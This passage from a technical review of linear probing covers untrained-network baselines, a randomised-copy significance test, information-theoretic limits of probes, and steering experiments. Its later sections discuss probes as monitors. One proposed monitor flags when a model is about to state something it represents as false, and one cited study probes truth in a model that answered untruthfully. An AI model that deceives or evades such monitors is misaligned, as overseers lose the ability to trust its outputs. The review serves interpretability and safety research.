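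Their score is the gain from pretraining divided by the gain from fine-tuning the whole network, with both gains measured from a network with random blocks:

score = (frozen − random) / (fine-tuned − random).

| Parameters in the blocks | Width | Random blocks | Pretrained, frozen blocks | Fully fine-tuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 128 | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 256 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
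| 18.9 million | 512 | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 768 | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

Pretraining added 12 to 19 points at every size, while a sixfold increase in width raised the random network's F1 by only 1.9 points. This fits the theory, because answering the question requires matching it to the right part of the sentence, which depends jointly on several words and their positions. Random attention mostly averages over the words, and widening the network does not enable it to do this matching.

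The score can be misleading. It fell from 0.60 to 0.47 as the networks grew, even though the gain from pretraining increased from 12.1 to 18.6 points, because fine-tuning gained even more, which increased the denominator.

Griffiths and Musolesi also trained the token embeddings along with the readout, so the readout was not strictly a linear probe. They did this because the input used a separator token in a way that was new to the networks. In the smallest network, the embeddings have about ten times as many parameters as the blocks. The embeddings were trained in both the random and the frozen pretrained networks, so comparing the two scores is fairer than taking either one alone. But the random network probably started with random embeddings, while the frozen one started with pretrained embeddings. If so, part of the gap comes from pretraining the embeddings rather than the blocks.

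Griffiths and Musolesi point out that the embeddings alone cannot determine who did what, since "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same tokens. But a readout that marks a span can still use the identity of each word, and a person is more likely than a park to be the answer to a "who" question. Testing a network with pretrained embeddings and random blocks would show how much word identity contributes.

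### Searching for readable single dimensions

The studies so far fit a weight for every activation. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, instead looked at one dimension at a time in language models. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they collected 50 example tokens and fed each token to the model on its own. A dimension scores well if its sign tends to be positive for the concept's tokens and negative for the rest of the vocabulary, or the reverse. If *p* is the share of the concept's tokens with a positive sign and *q* is the share of all other tokens, the score is

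½(1 + |*p* − *q*|).

A concept counted as discoverable if some dimension scored at least 0.75. In trained models, nearly all of the 175 concepts qualified. With random weights, none qualified in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. The best dimension's score averaged between 0.60 and 0.68 in the untrained models and between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained ones.

The theory predicts this failure. Untrained token vectors are arbitrary, so nothing distinguishes the animal tokens as a group from other tokens. If each sign were a coin toss, *q* would be about ½, and a score of 0.75 would require all 50 tokens to have the same sign. The chance of that is about 2 in 10¹⁵ for each dimension. With 2,560 such dimensions, as in Qwen 3.5-4B, the best would typically score about 0.63.

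Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the untrained models' scores above 0.5 to similarity between the input embeddings. But choosing the best of thousands of dimensions is enough to explain the scores of Qwen (about 0.61) and Gemma (about 0.60). Mistral's 0.68 is higher than this selection suggests, and the cause is unclear. The study used a single random seed, so the difference between models may not be reliable.

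A fitted linear probe could still succeed on the same models, because with 2,560 weights it could easily learn to separate the 50 animal tokens from a few hundred others. It should perform at chance on animal words it had not seen, at least when each word is a single token. Nalagatla and colleagues fitted probes to a trained model but report none for the untrained ones, so this prediction remains untested.

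### Which targets untrained networks support

The table orders the main targets roughly by how closely the untrained network matched the trained one. Where a study tested several networks, the table uses the best untrained and best trained scores, except that it uses the largest network's scores for semantic roles and Gemma's for single dimensions.

| Target | Measure | Untrained | Trained | What the target depends on |
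|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word occurs in a sentence | accuracy | 97.1% | 93.5% | one word |
| Whether a robot has a fault | score | 0.84 | 0.83 | simple signal statistics |
| Drug-likeness of a molecule | R² | 0.581 | 0.586 | several chemical properties |
| Tense of the main verb | accuracy | 86.6% | 90.2% | mostly one word |
| Whether neighbouring words are swapped | accuracy | 62.9% | 69.4% | order and usage |
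| Semantic roles | F1 | 26.1 | 44.7 | several words and their positions |
| Sentiment, from 300 tweets | accuracy | 57.8% | 86.3% | meanings of many words |
| Concepts in single dimensions | concepts found | 0 of 175 | 175 of 175 | similarity between words |

The sentence encoders in the first, fourth and fifth rows used pretrained word vectors, so their "untrained" scores partly reflect that pretraining. The protein properties that Lu and colleagues tested belong near the top of the table. The leading digit in the arithmetic task belongs in the middle, because the untrained encoder closed more than half of the gap between the raw digits and the trained encoder. The task of following a permutation probably belongs at the bottom, though its untrained network was not a fair test.

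The theory gets the broad order right. Probes of untrained networks generally do better on targets that depend on one word or on sums over the input than on targets that depend on joint properties of several words or on learned similarity. But this is a judgement after the fact, and it is easy to call a target simple once an untrained network has predicted it. None of these studies calculated a kernel or its eigenvalues. The theory alone doesn't predict that detecting robot faults should be easy and identifying their types hard, because that depends on what each fault does to the signals.

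A probe on the raw input often predicted an untrained network's results better than the theory did. Simple statistics matched the untrained network on robot faults, chemical descriptors matched or beat it on drug-likeness, and a plain average of word vectors came within 3 points of the best random sentence encoder. In these cases the untrained network did well mainly because the target was already easy to read from the input it passed on. Random features made a clear difference on fewer targets, such as MNIST digits, the leading digit in the arithmetic task, and sentence length, where the echo state network scored 18 points higher than the plain average.

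The theory also cannot predict the size of the gap between trained and untrained networks, because it describes only the untrained network. Training can even make a target harder for a probe to recover, as SkipThought's poor score on word identity suggests. Predicting the gap would require knowing which properties of the input the training objective preserves.

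## Using untrained copies as the null hypothesis

Most of the studies in the previous section compared a trained network with one or a few untrained ones and reported the gap in probe scores. But scores also vary between untrained networks because their random weights differ, so a small gap could be due to chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose a statistical test for this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

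The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

### The test

The test has four steps:

1. Fit a probe to the trained network and record its held-out score.
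2. Make *B* copies of the network with random weights.
3. Fit and score a probe on each copy in exactly the same way.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. If there are *k* of them, the p-value is *p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the trained network's score is one more draw from the distribution that produced the *B* copies' scores. The *B* + 1 scores are then interchangeable, so the trained network is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If it comes *m*th, then *p* = *m*/(*B* + 1), so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. Ties only raise the p-value.

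The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. With 100 untrained copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, however far the trained network outperforms them, because under the null hypothesis it has a 1 in 101 chance of being the best. Without the 1, the p-value would be zero whenever no copy matched the trained network, and no finite number of copies can justify that.

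Méloux and colleagues note that the test is valid for any number of copies, and that 20 are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. But a test with few copies is more likely to miss a real difference. If the trained network would outscore 99% of all possible copies, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 copies will match or beat it. If even one does, the p-value rises to 0.095. With 100 copies, the p-value stays below 0.05 as long as no more than four match or beat the network, and the chance of that is above 99%.

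Testing every layer separately raises the salmon study's multiple-comparisons problem again. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 layers, this lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0042, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 untrained copies. A single test that compares the trained network's best layer with each copy's best layer needs fewer copies. It is also fairer than picking the trained network's best layer and scoring the copies only there.

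The p-value accounts only for the randomness of the weights. All the probes use the same labelled examples, so a low p-value does not show that the gap would hold for other examples. The test also includes only one trained network, so the result may not hold for other networks produced by the same training procedure.

### Three experiments

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three targets, using ten-fold cross-validation throughout. In the paper's first version, they used 20 copies for each experiment.

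The first target was whether a film review is favourable. They averaged the activations of BERT, a transformer language model, over each of 1,000 sentences from the IMDb review site and fitted a probe at every layer. Every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 20 copies of the model with entirely random weights.

This is surprising because Vargas and colleagues found that probes on GPT-2 classified tweets much more accurately with pretrained weights than with random ones. The networks, texts and sample sizes were different, so the two results do not contradict each other. The BERT result also does not show that training added nothing, because a layer fails the test if even one of the 20 copies matches it, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

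The second target was the part of speech of words in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, the only layers that did significantly better than the random copies. Their advantage over the copies was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag. We should expect this because a probe on a random copy can still memorise the usual tag of each common word.

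The third target was the latitude and longitude of named places, tested on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and block-randomised copies of it. As the first section reported, the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the random blocks lowered it to about 0.38. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones in the early layers, and by the final layers the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the copies.

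Méloux and colleagues write that no false discoveries of the salmon kind can remain when the copies have entirely random weights. That is slightly too strong, because a test with a threshold of 0.05 still lets through up to 5% of them. They also call passing the test "a very low bar", which is fair.

### What to randomise

The copies determine what the test compares the trained network with, so different copies suit different questions.

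| Comparison | What it shares with the trained network | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | architecture and tokenizer | Did training make the target easier to read? |
| Blocks random | the trained embeddings as well | Did training the blocks help, given these embeddings? |
| One block random | all other weights | Does this block's training affect the score after it? |
| Earlier checkpoint | everything learned up to that step | Did later training help? |

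Researchers have used similar schemes to check other explanations of networks, such as maps of the pixels that influenced a decision. A catalogue of such checks by the German research centre DFKI lists randomising the whole network, single layers, or successive layers starting from the top or the bottom. A probe depends only on the weights up to the probed layer, so randomising from the top has no effect on the probe until it reaches that layer.

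Randomising one block gives the trained blocks after it activations unlike any they received in training, so a lower score may come from this mismatch and not from the loss of what the block computed. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, gives an example of how strong such mismatches can be. He copied all twelve blocks of a small GPT-2 trained on English stories into networks trained on computer code, and fitted a linear readout that predicted people's brain responses to sentences. The scores were at most about 0.07 when the networks kept their own embeddings. When he also copied the English embeddings, four of the blocks were enough to reach the original network's score of 0.114.

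An earlier checkpoint is a useful reference but rarely allows a significance test. Developers usually publish only one checkpoint for each step, and comparing against a single copy cannot give a p-value below 1/2. A test would need checkpoints from many training runs, all saved at the same step.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute. This comparison is useless for a linear probe with a ridge penalty, because the probe's predictions depend only on the inner products between activation vectors, and a rotation leaves those unchanged. Every rotated copy would tie with the trained network, and the p-value would be 1. Rotations are suitable for testing claims about individual dimensions, such as the search for single readable dimensions in the previous section. They also suggest shuffling the labels, but this tests only whether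 the activations have any relation to the target.

### Networks trained on something else

A network trained on different data can show whether the content of the training mattered. Parra trained 25 GPT-2 models, five on the English stories and five on each of four kinds of code. He also made three copies with random weights. For each model, he fitted ridge regressions from the activations to recordings of brain activity in people reading or listening to English. The table gives the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on held-out data, averaged over the twelve blocks.

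| Brain recordings | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (reading sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute (reading sentences) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank (listening to stories) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko (word by word) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The code-trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, but these were close to the scores of networks with random weights. Parra concludes that the code networks' scores mostly reflect what an untrained network of the same architecture achieves. On the first two datasets, training on English raised scores by about 0.05, but training on code did not.

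Three copies were too few to test that gain firmly. Every network trained on English beat every random one on both datasets, but the gain was not significant after Parra corrected for his twelve comparisons (*p* = 0.145). The difference between the English and code networks, with five of each, was significant on both datasets.

### Copies that are too easy to beat

Random layers can make a target harder to read from their output than from their input, as they did for place names. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) similarly reports that, in some brain regions, untrained transformers predicted brain recordings significantly worse than random word vectors alone.

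A trained network can therefore beat every copy just by losing less of the information in its embeddings. Suppose a trained layer in the place-name experiment had an R² of 0.42 and the copies all scored close to 0.38. The p-value would be as low as the number of copies allows, even though the layer scored below the embeddings' 0.45. Blocks that left the embeddings unchanged would pass the test too. A score above 0.45 is also needed to show that the trained blocks add geographic information.

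The looped transformer of Sesodia and colleagues is an extreme case of this problem. Probes on its untrained version performed at chance, so almost any trained network would have done better.

The remedy is to probe the input as well. For block-randomised copies the input is the embeddings, and for fully random copies it is the raw data or a few simple features of it. A simple baseline can also show what the copies' scores come from. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* found that two features, position in the text and the rate at which words appeared, accounted for more than 98% of the brain activity that an untrained GPT-2 XL could explain.

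### Weight scale and the ridge penalty

The choice of distribution for the random weights can decide the result. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* compared two untrained versions of GPT-2. The version with a standard software library's default initial weights predicted brain responses well above chance (*p* < 0.0001). The version with all weights drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 scored about zero. If we used the second version as the baseline, we would attribute the trained network's entire score to training.

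In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) made 156 block-randomised copies of trained language models, with weight scales from 0.005 to 1. With small weights, the activations of most copies drifted towards collapse, where a document's tokens vary in only a few directions. With large weights, most drifted towards noise, where tokens vary in many directions and documents are hard to tell apart. The activations of all eight trained models they measured stayed between these extremes.

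Song and colleagues fitted no probes, so the effect on probe scores is an inference. Collapse should make properties of single words, such as part of speech, harder for a probe to detect, and noise should do the same for properties of a whole text, such as sentiment. If so, an untrained copy could be a strong null for one target and a weak one for another.

The test is therefore worth running with more than one weight scale. Copies with the architecture's usual initial weights show what the network started with. Copies whose weight matrices have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, like two of the versions that Heap and colleagues used, show whether the score depends on the particular values of the weights or only on their overall size. If the trained network beats only one kind of copy, the result depends on the choice of scale, which has little to do with the target.

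The probe's ridge penalty can also favour either the trained network or its untrained copies. If a copy's activations are ten times smaller than the trained network's, the same penalty is effectively 100 times stronger, and the copy may score badly only because its probe is over-penalised. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the penalty separately for each network, using only the training data, as Parra did. The copies should get the same range of penalties and the same amount of tuning as the trained network.

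### The size of the gap

A p-value does not show how much training helped. With 100 copies, it is 0.0099 whether the trained network beats the best copy narrowly or by a wide margin. Méloux and colleagues therefore also report effect sizes, such as the 25 standard deviations in the place-name experiment.

An effect size in standard deviations can mislead because it depends on how much the copies vary. Wide copies have nearly the same kernel, so probes on them tend to get nearly the same score, and a tiny gap between the trained network and the copies can amount to many standard deviations. In the semantic-role study by Griffiths and Musolesi, pretraining raised F1 by 14.3 points in the second-smallest network and by 18.6 points in the largest. The random networks' scores had standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 points. The gains were therefore about 140 and 37 standard deviations, which makes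 the smaller gain look almost four times as large as the other.

With five random seeds, the lowest p-value the randomised-copy test could give was 1/6, or about 0.17. Neither gain could therefore be significant by this test, even though no random network came close to the pretrained ones.

A difference can also be statistically significant but small. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe for part of speech scored 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained recurrent network. If 100 untrained networks all scored within 0.1 points of that one, the difference would have a p-value of 0.0099, but the probe would still label only three more words correctly in every thousand.

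For these reasons, researchers should first report the gap between the trained network and its untrained copies in the probe's own units, such as points of accuracy or R², with the copies' spread and the p-value beside it. For a wide network, one could in principle use the kernel at initialization to predict the copies' average score without sampling any, but estimating their spread still requires sampling.

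## What decodability is evidence for

If a probe scores higher on a trained network than on untrained copies of it, training made the target easier to decode. Researchers often want to conclude more, for example that the network has a concept of the target or uses it to produce its output. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

### Four claims

Let *h* be the activations at one layer and *t* the target. The four questions from the first section correspond to four claims:

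- Presence: some function of *h*, however complicated, predicts *t* on new examples better than a guess that ignores *h*.
- Linear decodability: a linear probe on *h* predicts *t* on held-out examples better than a stated baseline.
- Learning: training made *t* easier to decode, so a probe scores higher on the trained network than on untrained networks of the same architecture.
- Use: changing *h* so that it encodes a different value of *t*, and leaving everything else in *h* alone, changes the network's output to match.

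Linear decodability implies presence, and so does use. Most other combinations are possible.

Information can be present without being linearly decodable. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. In some runs, the nonlinear network got about 95% of the validation answers right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%. In a standard transformer the output layer is linear, so whatever it reads from the final activations must be linearly decodable there.

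A target can also be decodable even when the network has not been trained. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) probes networks that classify particle tracks from nuclear physics detectors. Linear probes on untrained networks already did much better than a naive classifier. Training improved the results further, but it helped ResNet more than PointNet, whose untrained version was already very good at one of the tasks.

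It is harder to show that a model has learned a feature but does not use it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* tests how well probes can predict the share of a robot's task that remains. The probes were much more accurate on models trained on robot data than on the general vision-language model those models were built from. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at the first layer, enough to shift the predicted progress by 20 percentage points. Predictions from probes on later layers did not change, and the robot's planned actions did not become more like those from a later point in the task. This suggests that the model does not use this direction, though the intervention could have failed for other reasons.

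A network can also use information that training did not make easier to decode. For example, a probe can identify the latest word from an untrained language model's activations, and every trained language model uses the latest word. Equal probe accuracy on trained and untrained networks is therefore no evidence that the trained network fails to use the target.

### Why the information is almost always there

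Pimentel and colleagues argued that presence is close to a foregone conclusion. Let *S* be a sentence, *R* the activations that BERT computes from it, and *T* a grammatical property. The mutual information I(*T*; *R*) is the number of bits by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*, on average. Since BERT computes *R* from *S* alone, the data processing inequality gives

I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; *R*).

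Now suppose that no two sentences have the same activations. Then *S* can also be computed from *R*, so I(*T*; *R*) ≥ I(*T*; *S*), and the two quantities are equal. Finding grammatical information in BERT's activations therefore only confirms that the sentence contained it, whatever BERT has learned.

The argument requires different sentences to have different activations. Pimentel and colleagues considered this a mild assumption because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of it for transformers in which no position receives information from later ones, which excludes BERT. They showed that two different prompts have different activations at the last token with probability 1, both at random initialization and after any finite number of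 training steps.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' activation vectors as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random draw of the weights has probability zero of landing in. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts first differ at a position before the last, an attention head that copies the token from that position to the last one separates them.

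The activation function must be analytic, so GELU and tanh qualify but ReLU does not. The initial weights must also come from a distribution with a density, which excludes setting some of them to exactly zero, as Sesodia and colleagues did in their looped transformer.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Given the activations at every position, they could recover the text with an algorithm that works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same inversion problem and argues that the difficulty is finding the text efficiently, since only one text fits.

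### Ease of extraction

The usual reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that probes measure how easy information is to extract. They acknowledged this interpretation but pointed out that researchers had hardly begun to define ease. Their own results show why a definition is needed. They estimated how much part-of-speech information they could extract from multilingual BERT and from fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. BERT's activations determine the word, so in theory they contain at least as much of this information as the word's fastText vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, because a probe fitted to limited data could not extract all the information.

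Two proposals from 2020 measure how easily information can be decoded. Yilun Xu and colleagues defined usable information as the best average log loss a class of probes can achieve without seeing the activations, minus the best it can achieve with them. For example, two random bits determine their XOR, so the mutual information between the bits and the XOR is 1 bit. But the best linear probe on the bits gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. After a random ReLU layer with enough units, a linear probe can predict the XOR perfectly, and the usable information is 1 bit. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, unlike mutual information.

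Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to compute it is to send the labels in blocks and encode each block with a probe fitted to the earlier ones, so that a well-predicted label takes few bits. Suppose probes on two networks both reach 0.1 bits per label, but the first needs 100 labels to get there and the second needs 5,000. If each label takes 1 bit until then, sending 10,000 labels takes 1,090 bits with the first network and 5,500 with the second. The probes' final accuracy would not show this difference. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's arithmetic decoders showed the same pattern, since the untrained encoder caught up only when there were 50,000 training numbers.

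Probing is useful because it measures how easily information can be extracted, but easy extraction does not show that training is responsible. In the XOR example, a random layer raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit.

### How much a good score should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence for learning. We compare two hypotheses, that the network has learned to represent the target and that it has not. The odds after seeing a good probe score are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio,

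Pr(good score | learned) / Pr(good score | not learned).

Suppose a network that has learned the target reaches the score with probability 0.95. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the probability that a network that has not learned the target reaches the same score. All numbers are illustrative.

| Pr(good score, not learned) | Likelihood ratio | Good score, starting from 50% | Good score, starting from 10% | Poor score, starting from 50% |
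|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.1 | 53% | 11% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 3.2 | 76% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.02 | 47.5 | 98% | 84% | 5% |

In the first row, a good score barely changes the odds, because an untrained network would usually do well too. A poor score is more informative, lowering the probability from 50% to 25%. If the same network passed ten such easy tests and we could treat them as independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be only about 3. A single success on the hard target in the last row is far stronger evidence.

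Random-feature theory predicts that the probability in the left-hand column is high for targets that are simple functions of the input and low for targets that combine many inputs. For a particular network, we can estimate this probability as the share of untrained copies that reach the score, using the same copies as the randomised-copy test. If none of 100 copies reaches it, the probability is unlikely to be above 3%. A probability of 3% or less gives a likelihood ratio of at least about 32.

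One weakness of the estimate is that an untrained network is only one kind of network that has not learned the target. A network trained on something unrelated might have larger activations or better word embeddings, and might reach the score more often than an untrained one. The 0.95 is also a guess. A network could represent a target in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly, as in the modular division experiment, and a poor score would then be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

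### When random features are enough

Kutluozen and colleagues prove a proposition that explains why the probability for an untrained network can be close to 1. Its conditions are:

1. The features are independent random draws, and the average product of a feature's values on two inputs equals a continuous kernel.
2. No feature ever exceeds *K* in absolute value.
3. The target consists of *k* numbers, each of which is a function in the kernel's space with a norm of at most *B*.

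Then, if the layer has at least

*M* = *kK*²*B*²/(εδ)

random features, with probability at least 1 − δ there is a linear readout whose expected squared error, summed over the *k* numbers, is at most ε.

The proof follows the argument for random kitchen sinks, but limits the mean square of the coefficients instead of their maximum. The expected squared error for each number is then at most *K*²*B*²/*M*. Summing these errors over the *k* numbers and applying Markov's inequality gives the bound.

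Under the proposition, the width a target needs depends on its norm. In the worked example with 20 binary inputs and random cosine units, *K*² is 2 and *B*² is one divided by the target's eigenvalue. Guaranteeing an R² of 0.95 in half of all random draws then takes about 4,200 units for a linear target, 85,000 for a quadratic one and 1.7 million for a cubic one. The bound is very loose, since the spectral estimate for a quadratic target was an R² of 0.95 with 1,000 units. It still shows that smooth targets are easy to decode from a wide random layer and that targets with large norms, such as products of many inputs, remain hard. The proposition also concerns the best possible readout, so a probe fitted to limited data may do worse.

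Kutluozen and colleagues then tested a layer of practical width. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and western. Each scene had four people and two animals at known positions. They fitted ridge probes to 768 activations of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, to predict the 12 position coordinates. The average R² was 0.88 on the pretrained network and 0.33 on untrained copies. For the animals, which are small, the untrained score was 0.17.

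Much of this gap came from the probe. All the probes used the same ridge penalty, which was too strong for the untrained copies because their activations varied less. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained score to 0.66, though the gap for the animals remained. If "decodable" meant an average R² of at least 0.6, both networks would pass, but only the pretrained one would pass at 0.8. So at a width of 768, random features account for a large part of the score, but not all of it.

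### Predicting the activations from the target

Kutluozen and colleagues also ask how much of the representation the targets account for. They call a network a linear world model of a set of targets if its activations are a linear function of those targets plus a small remainder. At the other extreme, in what they call a kernel machine, a probe can decode the targets but most of the variation in the activations is unrelated to them.

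They propose three tests to tell the two apart. Reverse predictivity fits a regression from the targets to the activations and measures the share of the activations' variance it explains. Spectral concentration measures whether the activations' main directions of variation are linear functions of the targets. The transfer test fits a probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and scores it under another.

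For example, suppose a layer of 768 units stores two uncorrelated target numbers in two of its units and fills the other 766 with unrelated variation of the same size. A probe recovers both targets perfectly, so the ordinary R² is 1. The reverse R², for predicting the layer's activations from the targets, is 2/768, or about 0.3%.

The table compares forward and reverse scores. The simulation is the one from the first section, at a width of 1,024, with two hidden numbers as the target. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small during training.

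| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Simulation, trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Simulation, trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| DINOv3, pretrained | 0.88 | 0.18 |

In the simulation, the reverse score distinguishes networks that the forward score cannot. The pretrained DINOv3 does much better than its untrained copies on both scores but is far from a linear world model. Since 12 numbers can explain only part of a 768-dimensional representation, Kutluozen and colleagues also computed the highest reverse score that the activations' spectrum allows. In the underwater style, the pretrained network reached 35% of this maximum and the untrained one 5%.

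The gap between the networks also persisted across styles. Within a style, the average correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 for the pretrained network and 0.51 for the untrained one. For probes fitted on one style and tested on the other, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23.

However, reverse predictivity does not work as a general test of learning. On two standard sets of synthetic and robot images, the pretrained DINOv3 decoded the targets better than untrained copies but had a lower reverse R². The untrained copies' activations varied along only a few directions, so a few targets could explain more of their variance. Larger versions of DINOv3 also had higher forward scores and lower reverse scores than smaller ones. When a network represents many things, each tends to account for a smaller share of the variance, and a single yes-or-no property can explain at most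 the share that lies along the layer's main direction of variation. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that a low score rules out only a linear world model, and that their tests undervalue targets stored along directions with little variance. The transfer test seems more useful because it checks something that users of a probe usually need.

### Probes as monitors

If a probe is meant to raise an alarm, it may not matter whether the network learned the target or uses it. For example, adding the task-progress probe's direction did not steer the robot, but the probe could still detect failures. A monitor based on the probe compares the predicted progress with the time the task normally takes and raises an alarm when progress stalls. It was competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures.

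The same probe had an R² of 0.95, but its output hardly changed when the researchers replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction. It was probably reading progress from the camera images alone, so a monitor based on it would not detect that a robot was moving the wrong fruit. A version trained on altered instructions did respond to the change, but its R² on the original task was 0.33.

The score that matters for a monitor is the one on data like those it will be used on. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a language model to detect whether a patient's message describes a medical hazard. The probe's AUROC was 0.982, but the model's written answers identified only 65 of 144 hazards (45%). Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its output.

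That figure comes from comparing two different measures. The model also correctly classified 84% of the harmless messages, so its answers are equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.65, and the gap on the same measure is 33 points. The data may also have made the probe's task easier. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished this physician's writing from the patients' would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did better than that, but it might lose accuracy in a clinic, where all the messages come from patients.

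An untrained copy of the model or a classifier on the raw text is also a useful comparison for a monitor, and if it does as well, it is the simpler choice. Whether decodability is enough to justify a monitor depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Any good classifier of the input can detect whether a message describes a hazard, because that is a fact about the input. A monitor that flags when a model is about to give an answer it represents as false has to detect a fact about the model, and an untrained copy has nothing corresponding to it. If the monitor's probe reads something correlated with the model's state, instead of what drives its output, it could stop working when that correlation breaks.

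### Reading a direction and changing the output

Several studies from 2026 tested whether decodable information can change what a model does. Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed hazards with four methods. The most successful added to the activations a vector pointing from missed hazards towards detected ones. At its strongest setting, it corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections. Of the other three, one did no better than random changes, one changed nothing, and one broke as many answers as it fixed.

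A failure to steer does not prove that the model ignores the information. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Adding fixed vectors to the activations in 29 ways had practically no effect on the model's accuracy. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so the method itself worked.

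Liu then removed the decoded direction from the activations, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The model evidently depended on something along that direction. But about 88% of the direction coincided with a more general difference between correct and incorrect answers, so accuracy may have fallen because the removal damaged that difference rather than the specific signal. Liu also found that probes and simple differences between class averages pointed in quite different directions but classified failures equally well. This is expected in 4,096 dimensions, where many hyperplanes can separate the same examples, so we cannot tell from a probe's accuracy whether its direction is the one to change.

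Liu's results also support the defence of monitoring. A related probe, which predicted whether an answer was correct, could be used to decide when the model should abstain. Its AUROC on a separate test set was 0.610, which is modest but higher than that of five other uncertainty measures.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a truth probe uses with those that affect the model's output. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features and ranked these twice, by alignment with the probe's weights and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that appeared only on the probe's list changed 6% of the answers, and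 removing 16 random features changed 1%.

Part of this result follows from the method, because Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly for their effect on the output. Comparing the probe's own features with random ones is more informative. Most of what the probe read had little effect on the answers, though it did have some.

Some null results are weak evidence because the experiment could not have detected an effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered with perfect accuracy whether a statement was true, from a model that never answered rivals truthfully. Adding small multiples of the truth direction to the activations produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials per setting. But the rate of truthful answers was already zero, so the test could detect only an increase, and the largest change was 8.6% of the activations' typical size. *When Answer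 Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set a validity check for its steering experiment in advance. The check failed, and the study draws no causal conclusion in either direction.

Conversely, a vector can influence a model's behavior even when a given readout cannot decode it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations, could not decode them. But the logit lens is a fixed readout and a trained probe might have succeeded, so this finding, like every other result about decodability, depends on the choice of readout.
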